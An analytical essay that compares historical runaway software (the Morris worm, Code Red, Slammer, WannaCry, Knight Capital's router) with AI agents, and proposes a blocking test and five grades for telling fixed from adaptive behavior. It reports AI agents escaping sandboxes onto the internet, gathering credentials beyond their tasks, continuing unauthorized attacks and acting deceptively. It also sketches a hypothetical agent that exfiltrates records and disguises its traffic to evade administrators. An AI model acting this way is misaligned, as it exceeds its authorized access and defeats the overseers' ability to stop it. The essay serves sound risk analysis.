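# Runaway Automation as Evidence about AI Agents: Fixed versus Adaptive Behavior

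## The comparison between runaway programs and AI agents

In July 2001 the White House moved its website to a numeric address one digit away from the old one. The Code Red worm, then spreading through hundreds of thousands of web servers, could not find the site, according to GCN's *White House sidesteps Code Red worm* (2001). In July 2026 OpenAI's security team closed a weakness that AI agents had exploited inside the company's systems. Three days later, agents had reached the internet another way, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

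Both are cases of runaway automation: software or a machine that goes on causing harm which its makers or operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Code Red fits the definition imperfectly because its author meant to attack the White House site, but once released, the program ran by itself and caused disruption well beyond that target. The Morris worm of 1988 is a clearer example. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, recounts that a Cornell graduate student released the worm to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made it clog some 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Trading programs that flooded a market with faulty orders are another example.

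People on both sides of the argument about AI risk cite cases of runaway programs. Some take them as proof that software escapes human control and does damage its makers never planned. Others answer that this has been happening for decades without a global catastrophe. But the old programs mostly repeated what their makers had built into them, whereas an AI agent that meets an obstacle can work out something else to do. This difference complicates both arguments, though it is not obvious how much it matters or which side it favors.

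### Terms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a person's help. *The Code Red Worm*, a column in Communications of the ACM, explains that a worm runs alone, while a virus attaches itself to another program. The column also counts "passive" programs that travel with email as worms, but the most relevant precedents for AI agents are active worms, which break in through security weaknesses.

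Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that each traditional worm had a fixed set of methods, which its author built in when designing it. Patches, which are software changes that close particular weaknesses, were therefore enough to interrupt its spread where people installed them. WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive worms of 2017, exploited a weakness for which a patch had been available for months.

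*Controller*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, defines a controller as a device or program that automatically regulates some variable. A thermostat, for example, responds to the room all day, but its only response to cold is to switch on the heating. If someone has cut off the gas, it will keep signaling for heat. Its behavior is fixed, meaning that the designers settled every possible response before the system started running. Adaptive behavior changes when the first way fails, in ways nobody listed in advance, to reach the same goal. Many machines react to their surroundings without being adaptive in this sense, and the two are easy to confuse.

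NIST's *Sandbox* defines a sandbox as a restricted environment that gives an untrusted program only the permissions it needs and usually denies it access to the file system or the network. For AI models, it is often an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that carries out the actions the model chooses. A sandbox is meant to prevent a program from getting out before anything has gone wrong, whereas a patch usually comes after someone has found a vulnerability.

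An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. A reckless agent is one that disregards limits and does harm in pursuit of its task, without seeking lasting power for itself.

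### Planning, patches and the defender

The comparison turns on three abilities: making a new plan, getting round a patch, and modelling the defender.

Making a new plan means working out a sequence of steps that nobody wrote down beforehand. Guan and colleagues distinguish encoded logic, attack steps that an author compiles into a worm before releasing it, from generated logic, which a language model composes after inspecting the target machine. They built a worm that runs on generated logic, and it spread through an isolated test network. This shows that a worm can spread using steps it generates itself, though the test network was seeded with known weaknesses, which made it easier to infect than a well-maintained one.

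A system can get round a patch without being able to make new plans, and it can make new plans without being able to get round a patch. Some old worms carried several exploits, so closing one hole left the others open, and the worm needed no plan to use them. A system that produces plan after plan can still fail if every plan relies on the hole that was patched. Guan and colleagues note that small language models tend to retry an exploit that has already failed. The defender needs to know whether the system has any other route to its goal after the patch. Defenders can take apart a program with a fixed repertoire and count its routes, but an agent has no complete list of routes to find.

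Modelling the defender means representing what the people trying to stop or check the system know and will do. The Morris worm erased its tracks and disguised itself as ordinary scripts because Morris had thought about the administrators, but the program could not revise his guesses when they did something he had not foreseen. An AI agent might be able to revise its guesses, though perhaps not well. In its risk assessment of February and March 2026, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes, the testing organization METR found that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. Models have improved since then, so the finding is better evidence that the three abilities develop unevenly than of the current level of any one of them.

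### Two opposite inferences

A reference class is a group of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. If the worms and the trading failures are the reference class for AI agents, the estimated probability of catastrophe is low, because there were many incidents and none caused a global disaster, though some caused large losses. There are two reasons to distrust this estimate, one suggesting that it is too low and the other that it is too high.

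On one view, the old cases understate the risk from AI agents. The harm stayed limited partly because people could largely stop a program by finding the route it was using and closing it. This may not stop an agent that can find another route, so the limited harm in the old cases is not good evidence that such an agent would also do limited harm. The argument is strong if patches ended the old outbreaks, but weaker if people ended them by cruder means. During the Morris outbreak, someone at MIT urged people to sever their network connections, which stops an adaptive program about as well as a fixed one, provided that people act in time and the program has no other link to the outside.

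The opposite view is that the old cases overstate the risk. A worm's code has nothing that makes it stop when it causes damage, whereas an adaptive system can notice harm and accept correction. The ability that lets an agent change its plan after reading an error message also lets it abandon the plan when it sees signs that it is hurting someone.

There is some evidence that AI agents can notice harm and stop. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. One internal research model had concluded that it was working on a replica of the whole internet. When it realized that the internet was real, it stopped its attack, which Code Red could not have done. But when Anthropic's researchers re-ran the episode from various points, the model carried on attacking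 in most of the runs. Claude Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Agents can therefore notice harm, but how often they act on what they notice varies a good deal between models and even between runs of the same model.

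The two inferences are compatible, because they concern different steps in the same chain. Once people have tried to block a runaway system, roughly:

chance of further serious harm = chance that the system gets past the block × chance that it does not then stop by itself

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worm gets past a block one time in ten and never stops by itself. It then gets past the block and keeps going 10% of the time. Suppose an agent gets past the same block five times in ten, but notices the harm and stops in six out of ten of those cases. It gets past and keeps going 20% of the time, so judging it by the worm's record would understate the danger. If the agent instead stops in nine out of ten of those cases, the figure is 5%, and the worm's record would overstate the danger. Knowing that an agent can adapt is therefore not enough to tell which way the worm's record misleads.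 That depends on how often the agent gets past the block and how often it then stops, and neither rate is well known.

The second rate is also easy to overestimate. The agents that get past a block may well be the ones least inclined to stop, in which case the stopping rate among agents in general is too high an estimate for them. Where many agents run at once, a few that continue may be enough to cause harm. OpenAI reports that some agents declined to join the intrusion of July 2026, but it went ahead without them.

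### Reckless and power-seeking agents

How far accidents can serve as precedents depends on the type of AI failure. A power-seeking agent tries to gain and keep money, computing power, access or influence, either for their own sake or because they help with almost any goal. Its interests conflict with those of the people who might shut it down, so it has a continuing reason to hide from them and resist them. A reckless agent is only trying to complete its task, and the harm is a by-product. Anthropic describes recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve the task "even when this could lead to harm."

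Runaway programs and AI agents can both end in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This is a much higher bar than runaway automation, which requires only that people cannot stop a system promptly. The report finds that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and the lack of direct evidence helps explain why people look to precedents.

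Most of the documented misbehavior so far looks reckless. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. A case reported by OpenAI is harder to classify. OpenAI writes that in July some of its agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Seizing access to pass a test is still reckless under the definition above, but keeping it after the test no longer mattered would be a different kind of misbehavior. An observer who sees only the seizure may not be able to tell the two apart.

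Reckless agents are the AI failure most like an accident, so writers often compare them to accidents. The Foundation for American Innovation essay treats the July incident as a "normal accident," the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex technological systems make almost inevitable, and compares it at length with the Morris worm. It also quotes Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, who called the incident the "most consequential hack" since that worm. Joyce's comparison conveys how serious the incident was, while the essay uses the worm to argue that society can learn from such shocks and even ought to welcome them.

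Runaway programs and reckless AI agents both lack malice, but that likeness does not automatically extend to how they respond to attempts to stop them. A Cornell commission later concluded that the design of Morris's worm showed a "reckless disregard" for consequences. That recklessness was the programmer's and ended once he released the worm, which could only repeat itself. In Anthropic's assessment, "reckless" describes the model, which makes a new choice at every step and can be reckless again after each attempt to stop it. The difference between fixed and adaptive behavior therefore matters most for reckless agents. Few people would expect to learn much from a worm about a system that deliberately works against its overseers, but the comparison with a reckless agent seems natural, so a reader can accept it without asking whether the two systems would respond alike when blocked.

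### The order of judgment

To judge what a runaway program shows about AI agents, it is safest to start with whether the program's behavior was fixed and whether that affected how the episode ended. If a person rewrote the program between outbreaks, that person did the adapting, and the episode is evidence more about attackers than about software.

The next step is to classify the agent. The classification should be for a specific agent with specific tools, facing a specific kind of block, because a model that replans easily when a command fails may still be poor at guessing what a security team will do. The classification may well differ across the three abilities.

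It makes sense to adjust the estimate only after that. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the feature that has changed contributed to the old outcome. If a patch ended the outbreak and the agent can get around patches, the old record deserves much less weight. The record keeps roughly the same weight if cutting the power ended the outbreak and would also stop the agent. Any tendency of the agent to stop when it notices harm then shifts the estimate in the other direction, based on how often it does so in tests.

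Only some arguments that cite a runaway program as a precedent for AI agents depend on the two being alike. The Morris worm prompted the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. This response shows that a shock can push institutions into preparing for the next one, whether or not AI agents adapt. But citing the worm to show that a few administrators working through the night could contain the next escape assumes that the next escape will behave like the worm.

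## How to tell whether a system's behavior is fixed or adaptive

A program that knows only one method can look just like a program that could find others, until that method fails. William James illustrated the difference in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings follow a fixed path straight to a magnet, and if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card forever, though they could reach the magnet by going around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but for him "it is the end which is fixed," so if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way.

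### The blocking test

The blocking test applies James's comparison to any system by blocking the route the system is using and observing what it does next. The test has five steps.

1. Name the goal as something an observer can check, such as "the file reaches the server."
2. Close the route in use, and make sure that at least one other route is open.
3. Before watching, write down what a fixed system would do.
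4. Observe, for long enough that the system could find out that the route is closed.
5. If the system does something new, find out whether its designers had listed that response in advance.

The second step matters because a fixed system and an adaptive one will both fail if there is no way around the obstacle. Many real incidents are uninformative for this reason. If the administrators cut every connection, for example, nobody learns how the program would have responded to a smaller obstacle. The third step guards against hindsight bias, since almost any behavior can look cunning or stupid once the outcome is known.

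An experiment James describes shows why the last step is needed. If a physiologist puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. James's contemporaries Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose. They reasoned that a mere mechanism would not switch feet, just as a shotgun trigger that fires one barrel does not fire the other when the first is empty. But the spinal cord might simply contain a second reflex that moves the left foot when the stinging continues. Both responses would then be fixed, and we could not tell this by watching the frog, no matter how long we watched.

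Reading an old worm's code can show whether its behavior is fixed or adaptive. For an AI agent, the best evidence is whether the new behavior depends on details the designers could not have known, such as a password someone had left in a file on one particular machine.

The test also shows only what a system does, which may be less than it could do. An agent that stops and reports the obstacle may have found no way around it, or it may have found one and chosen not to use it.

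### Feedback and purpose

Much of the vocabulary for this kind of test comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The device was meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

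Rosenblueth and his coauthors classify behavior by an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside how the object works inside. They call behavior purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo's behavior fits this definition, but a roulette wheel's does not, and neither does a clock's, even though a clock runs in an orderly way. They then divide purposeful behavior by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. Signals from the target correct the torpedo's course, but a snake's strike is too fast for correction. Corrected behavior may also be predictive. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source that attracts it.

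This classification helps name a system's goal, and it works equally well for animals, worms and language models. But none of its divisions separates fixed from adaptive behavior. The torpedo has a purpose and uses feedback, yet its designers decided in advance how it would respond to every signal. If a net hung in front of the ship, the torpedo would presumably behave like the filings.

Software can be adaptive even though its code and inputs determine what it does. Rosenblueth and colleagues argued similarly that purposeful systems can be as deterministic as any others. A language model's trained weights may determine how it responds to a blocked route, but if nobody could have listed that response beforehand, a defender could not have closed the new route in advance.

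### A causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes a similar idea. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the flow completely, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Seeing the rock block one pipe is not enough to tell whether it would adapt.

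Their small example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the ground. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

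So the mouse should go right. If someone then changes the ice so that the mouse lands on its chosen side only a quarter of the time, a mouse that wants the cheese should set off to the left, because it will slip to the right three-quarters of the time. A wind-up toy that always goes right would reach the cheese as often as the mouse before the change, but less often after it.

In the formal version, every ordinary variable (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) has a mechanism, which sets how that variable depends on the others. The mechanisms in this example are the mouse's decision rule, p, and q. An experimenter varies one mechanism and holds the others fixed. If varying p changes the decision rule, the experimenter draws an arrow from p to the rule. The wind-up toy's rule gets no arrows because it stays the same when p or q varies.

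A further experiment can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenter arranges things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse wants cheese, it will stop responding to changes in the ice, but if it simply likes being on the right, it will keep responding. This is a good check on the first step of the blocking test, where it is easy to name the wrong goal.

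Closing a route changes what a system's actions lead to, so the blocking test is a rough version of this procedure. Two conditions set by Kenton and colleagues also apply to the test. First, the system must be able to learn of the change. Even a clever mouse will go the wrong way if it has had no chance to discover the new ice. Second, their proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that each agent always makes the best choice available. Real systems make mistakes, so one failure to adapt does not show that a system cannot adapt.

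The definition doesn't specify where the new behavior must come from, so a program that moves on to the second method in a list might meet it if the observer counts the switch as a change of policy. This is why the blocking test needs its last step.

### Five grades of behavior

Several kinds of system fall between a clock and a scheming opponent, and it helps to sort them into five grades. For example, a hypothetical program copies a company's customer records to an outside server every night. An administrator blocks the server's address to stop the copying.

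Grade 1 behavior is a fixed sequence of steps, like the movement of a clock. A grade 1 copying program runs the same steps every midnight and fails each time.

Grade 2 is feedback on one variable, as in a thermostat. The program measures how much data is arriving and adjusts its speed. No speed works behind the block, but the program can still do new damage. If its designers made it send more whenever less arrives, it will flood the company's own network. Feedback can therefore make a system run away without any planning. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a machine that corrects its course too strongly swings further to each side until it misses the target.

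At grade 3, the system chooses from a repertoire. For example, a program carries the addresses of three servers and tries the second when the first fails. An administrator who has a copy of the program can read the list and block all three.

At grade 4, the system makes plans while running. The copying program is now an AI agent with instructions to get the records to the outside server. It reads the error message, looks around the machine, finds that the company's email still works and mails the records out in pieces. The administrator can close the email account too, but has no list of what the agent will try next. Taking away the agent's access to the records, or shutting down the computer it runs on, would be safer. The worm that Guan and colleagues built is also at grade 4.

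Grade 5 adds a model of the defender. The agent expects the administrator to notice large attachments, so it sends small ones that look like invoices, and it opens another channel before anyone closes the first. A quiet network is then much weaker evidence that the block has worked. The system must be able to revise the model itself, so the Morris worm's disguises do not count. Forecasting alone is not enough, since an anti-aircraft predictor can extrapolate a pilot's course with a formula its designers chose.

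The line between fixed and adaptive behavior falls between grades 3 and 4, and it can be hard to draw. A program that can try five methods in any order has 120 possible sequences, and its author may not have thought of most of them. But if blocking those five methods stops the program, it is still choosing from a fixed set. An AI agent's tools matter as much as its model. An agent that can call only three narrow functions has few ways to act, however inventive it is, while the same model with a command line and an internet connection has more than anyone could list.

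How firmly a system keeps to its goal is separate from whether its behavior is fixed or adaptive. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports a scale of goal persistence by Chiappetta and Mahari. Level 0 is purely reactive behavior, a system at level 1 can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and a system at level 3 keeps to long-term plans under mild disturbance. A grade 1 program is as persistent as a system can be, yet it is the easiest kind to stop. An agent that keeps making new plans may still drop the whole project when a user objects.

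### How the test goes wrong

Varied behavior is easily mistaken for adaptive behavior. A computer worm that picks its targets at random, for example, does something different each time and may get past an obstacle by luck. Comparing the system's behavior with and without the obstacle helps distinguish the two. If the behavior varies just as much, and in the same ways, without the obstacle, the variation is not a response to it.

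Another mistake is to test the wrong unit. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will not adapt, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, kept changing in response to its opponents because its creators kept releasing new versions. The right unit depends on the purpose of the test. A defender has to deal with the creators as well as the program, but a test of what software does without human help has to exclude them. Similarly, if a user reads an AI agent's error message and types in a new approach, the user did the adapting.

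An observer can also look for adaptation over the wrong timescale. Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy learned by trial and error usually stays frozen after training and would change only if someone retrained it. A language model's weights also normally stay the same while it works, but the text of an error message becomes part of its input and can change what it does a moment later. An observer who looks only for changes in the weights would therefore call a resourceful agent fixed, while one who watches for a year would credit the agent with improvements its developers made. For a runaway system, it is sensible to look for adaptation within the time people have to stop it.

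Finally, people take one anecdote as proof. The digger wasp Sphex has long been the standard example of rigid behavior. It stocks its burrow with paralyzed crickets for its young. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance, goes in alone to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 doing this to one wasp forty times, always with the same result. Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behavior that looks intelligent, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years.

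In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the original reports and found that they had never supported the popular claim that the wasp repeats its burrow inspection endlessly if its cricket is moved. Fabre found a second colony whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few rounds. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp that did the same after four moves on two of the days and seven on another. In the largest experiment, published by Jane Brockmann in 1985, 31 wasps had their prey moved up to fifteen times each. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. The popular version came from a 1963 book by the engineer Wooldridge, who left out the Peckhams' result even though his apparent source gave it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

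The cricket experiment is also a poor blocking test, because moving the cricket sends the wasp back one step but leaves its route open. The usual method would work the next time if the experimenter left the cricket alone. Repetition may even be useful. Brockmann thought it kept prey from getting stuck in the burrow, and the ethologist Walter Teschner observed that some wasps go inside to turn around.

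This doesn't show that the wasps plan, since dropping one step from a routine could still be a choice from a small repertoire. One of Teschner's wasps came closer to inventing something. After losing its caterpillar down a steep slope six times, it gripped the animal by the middle and braked it with its legs. Other wasp behavior seems rigid. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* reports that mothers of one solitary species appeared to give each offspring a set amount of food and did not add more to compensate. How adaptive a wasp's behavior is depends on the species and the task, and AI agents vary in a similar way.

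Keijzer suggests that people kept repeating the story partly because it could support opposing views. Some used it to show that insects lack real minds, others to show that human minds are mechanisms too, and neither group had much reason to check it. Examples of runaway programs can also be used on both sides of an argument, so people could easily repeat them without checking them.

Famous evidence of flexibility can be just as shaky. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked it and offered twelve long new paths that fanned out from a round table. Of 53 rats, 19 took the path that led most directly to where the food had been, compared with the four or five expected if they had chosen among the twelve at random. But the only lamp in the room stood just behind the food, so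 the rats may have been running toward the light. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light looked much the same from the two neighboring paths, yet only five rats took them.

The blocking test was well designed, but its result has replicated poorly. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (2018) tested people in a virtual version of the maze and did not find the effect. It also describes the original rats as having "overwhelmingly" chosen the direct route, although nearly two thirds of them had not. A meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), found poor replicability and little evidence that animals take shortcuts in this maze.

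A single run in which a system finds an unlisted route shows that it can adapt, but a risk estimate requires knowing how often it does. Repeated failure is weaker evidence of fixed behavior than it looks. A system that finds another route in a quarter of runs will still fail ten times in a row in about 6% of ten-run series (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056).

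## What stopped past worms and faulty trading software, and who adapted them

Programmers took apart the code of the best-known worms within days and wrote down the methods in it, which nobody can do with a digger wasp. For these programs, we can therefore usually complete the last step of the blocking test, which is to check whether the designers had listed a response in advance.

A worm often serves two goals. It copies itself to new machines, and its author may also want it to do something there, such as flood a website with traffic. Blocking one goal may not affect the other, so the test has to treat them separately.

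### The Morris worm's built-in routes

*The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) describes the Morris worm based on three reconstructions of its code. The worm tried up to three attacks on each machine it found, in a set order, and skipped the rest once one succeeded. It first tried to open a remote shell, which needs no password between machines that trust each other. Then it sent 536 bytes to "finger", a service that gives out information about users. This was more than the service had room for, and the excess ran as commands. Finally, it used a debugging option in the common mail program sendmail that let a message carry commands. The worm also guessed passwords, starting with variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words and finally the machine's own dictionary. A correct guess could open that user's accounts on other machines.

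Administrators soon saw that the worm arrived through the mail program, and many sites shut off their mail, unintentionally testing whether blocking one route would stop it. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, report from MIT that this was a serious mistake. The worm still had its other routes, and without mail, some critical messages about how to stop it were delayed by as long as twenty hours.

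The worm looked more inventive to outside observers than it was. On Thursday, the day after the release, the MIT team suspected that it was attacking every network service in turn through an unknown flaw the services shared. At about six that evening, an engineer saw an attack coming from a machine that his colleagues had thought immune because its mail program no longer had the debugging option. The worm had entered through finger. Morris had built in that route before releasing the worm, but an observer without the code might reasonably have concluded that the worm had found a new way in. The worm was choosing from a repertoire, which is grade 3 behavior.

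Eichin and Rochlis rated the defenses people tried against the worm. Fixing only the mail program or only finger did not stop it, but cutting a site off from the network did, and so did renaming the compiler and the linker. Every route ended with the worm sending over a small piece of source code and having the target machine compile it, so blocking that step stopped all the routes at once, including any that nobody had discovered yet. A group at Berkeley published this advice by 5 a.m. on Thursday, less than twelve hours after the outbreak began.

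An even simpler defense was to create a directory called "sh" in the folder the worm used. The worm's script deleted any file with that name and, if one was still there afterward, gave its own program a different name. But the script checked only for ordinary files. A directory survived the deletion and passed the check, so the worm tried to write its program under a name that was already taken, and failed. Morris had planned for a file that couldn't be deleted but not for a directory, so this defense worked every time.

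Morris's best-known precaution did more harm. When two copies of the worm met on one machine, one was supposed to quit. An administrator could have exploited this by running a fake copy that made the real ones quit, so Morris had one copy in seven skip the check and never quit. Spafford inferred this purpose from the code, and eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* gives the same purpose, citing court documents. In eWeek's version, though, the worm copied itself after every seventh "yes" from a machine that already had it. Spafford's account of the mechanism is probably more reliable, since it comes from the code.

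The rule relied on an assumption about the defender that the program could not revise. It added to the load on infected machines, as did timing errors in the check itself. For example, if several copies reached a clean machine at once, most would fail to register, and later checks could not stop them. Copies that were due to quit kept guessing passwords for a while first. Eichin and Rochlis think these flaws were critical to the worm's failure, because the overload made people notice it.

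Morris adapted before he released the worm. Mail logs at Cornell show someone testing the sendmail attack from 19 October 1988. The tests increased on 29 October, and an analyst who studied the logs believed the author was trying to send the finished program through the mail connection, which could not carry it. On 2 November the attack reappeared, now sending a small piece of source code that fetched the rest of the program. If the analyst was right, Morris met an obstacle and found a way around it, which his program could not do.

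### Attacks on an address that had moved

Code Red followed a fixed monthly schedule. Moore, Shannon and claffy explain in *Code-Red* that an infected server tried to infect others from the 1st to the 19th, attacked the White House website from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant until the next month. Communications of the ACM points out that the White House only had to change one digit of the website's numeric address to avoid the attack, because the worm stored that address instead of the site's name.

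Accounts differ on what the infected machines did next. Woodfield (2001), in *Re: Good Job, White House!*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, wrote that the worm first checked whether anything answered at the old address, got no reply and went dormant. Scientific American's *Code Red* (2001) reported that it attacked the inactive site. In both accounts, the worm did not look up the site's new address, though any web browser could have done so. The episode is a good blocking test because another route was open and the program did not take it, which puts Code Red's attack at grade 1.

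Moving the website did not stop Code Red from spreading. The worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours on 19 July 2001. Most of them stopped spreading it at midnight, Greenwich time, when its author had programmed the spreading phase to end. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver found in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) that machines with wrong clocks kept it alive until 1 August, when it began to spread again.

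By then some owners had installed the patch, and Staniford and colleagues estimated the effect from the worm's growth. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. Each infected machine wastes more of its attempts as *a* rises, so the share grows at the rate

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

The curve fitted to the July outbreak had a K of about 1.8, and the August curve had a K of about 0.7. The program was the same, so the difference should reflect how many vulnerable servers were left to find. The ratio of 0.7 to 1.8 suggests that a little under 40% of them remained in August. Moore and colleagues surveyed the infected machines and found less patching than this implies. Only 32% were patched before the worm returned, and the share then rose to 64%. Some owners may have protected their machines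 in other ways, which would explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

On either estimate, many people had fixed the vulnerability, and the worm could not get around the fix. Yet Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of 1 August.

Woodfield expected the next such worm to avoid Code Red's mistake. Blaster, which appeared in August 2003, did target a domain name, windowsupdate.com, so changing the site's numerical address would not have been enough to stop the attack. But that name only forwarded visitors to Microsoft's real update site, and Microsoft retired it shortly before the attack was due to start on 16 August. The update service kept running under its other name, which was not in Blaster's code. Blaster kept spreading among unpatched Windows machines, as Code Red had among unpatched servers.

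### Slammer and WannaCry

The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows that a late block can make little difference. The worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, addressed to port 1434, the numbered entry point for one function of Microsoft's database software. Unlike Code Red, it did not have to wait for each target to reply before sending itself, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the true number was higher because errors in the worm's random-number generator hid some machines from their monitors. *Slammer* (2023), a retrospective from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, gives a total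 of roughly 75,000 and describes the day as the closest the commercial internet had come to a total meltdown.

Within an hour, many sites were blocking all traffic to port 1434. The worm couldn't switch to another port, so its copies kept sending packets into the filters, which is grade 1 behavior. The block was very easy because little else of importance used that port. If the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, a filter might have done more damage than the worm. Even so, the block only relieved the congestion. Moore and colleagues found that the first filters went up long after almost every susceptible machine had been infected.

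The ability to adapt would therefore have made almost no difference to the outcome. Slammer disrupted cash machines and an emergency call center near Seattle by clogging networks, but it carried no code to damage the machines it infected. With such code, the same fixed program could have wiped tens of thousands of databases before anyone blocked it.

WannaCry, in May 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded money to unlock them. On each new machine, it first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned, and it quit if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address on the first day and registered it, mainly to track infections. New copies of the worm then quit wherever they could reach the address, but those on networks that blocked it carried on. A common explanation for the check is that the worm's creators wanted to detect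 analysts' test computers, which often simulate a reply from any address. If so, they had tried to anticipate the defenders, as Morris had, and the precaution again worked against them.

### Knight Capital's order router

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of software that had no opponent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an order of October 2013. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its servers still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop the smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If switched on after that, the function would keep sending orders regardless of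 how many had already been filled.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its eight servers, reusing the signal that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician missed one server. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the signal reached that server and started Power Peg. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 per customer order.

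Knight's engineers did not know the cause, and in one attempt to fix the problem they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, and incoming orders still carried the signal, so they began doing what the eighth had been doing. The staff had made the loss bigger by responding to the wrong problem, and the program had not changed its behavior in response to being blocked.

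Power Peg was designed as a grade 2 system, which corrects itself using one measurement, and without that measurement it fell to grade 1. Its rigid behavior made it easy to stop in principle, but only for someone who knew what it was doing. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Knight's failure is a cleaner test than the Flash Crash of 2010, in which many firms' programs were reacting to one another.

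### People who rewrote the worms

So far, no program has found a route that its makers had not supplied. Several of these worms returned in versions that addressed an earlier weakness, but in every case a person had made the change.

The Code Red that infected 359,000 machines was the second version of the worm. The first had appeared a week earlier, on 12 July, with an error in how it chose targets. Its random-number generator started from the same value, or seed, on every machine, so each new copy tried the same addresses as the copies before it. Most of those addresses belonged to machines that were already infected or were not vulnerable, but the worm could not change its list in response to failed attempts. Moore and colleagues saw one copy after another probe the same 23 addresses on a network they were monitoring.

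On 19 July a version with a varying seed began to spread. Moore and colleagues say that this was the only difference in the code, while Staniford and colleagues list other changes, including that the worm no longer defaced websites. It is unclear whether the original author fixed the seed. The security company eEye had published an analysis of the first version, and Communications of the ACM mentions that some people blamed the analysis for the improved worm. If they were right, the defenders' work helped whoever fixed the worm to find the error.

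Others then built on the same weakness. Code Red II, released on 4 August, shared no code with Code Red but exploited the same vulnerability. It concentrated on nearby addresses, sending only one probe in eight to an address chosen from the whole internet, and it left a back door that gave outsiders full control of the machine. In September, a worm called Nimda spread by at least five methods, including looking for the back doors Code Red II had left. The series improved in about two months, although the behavior of each program was fixed.

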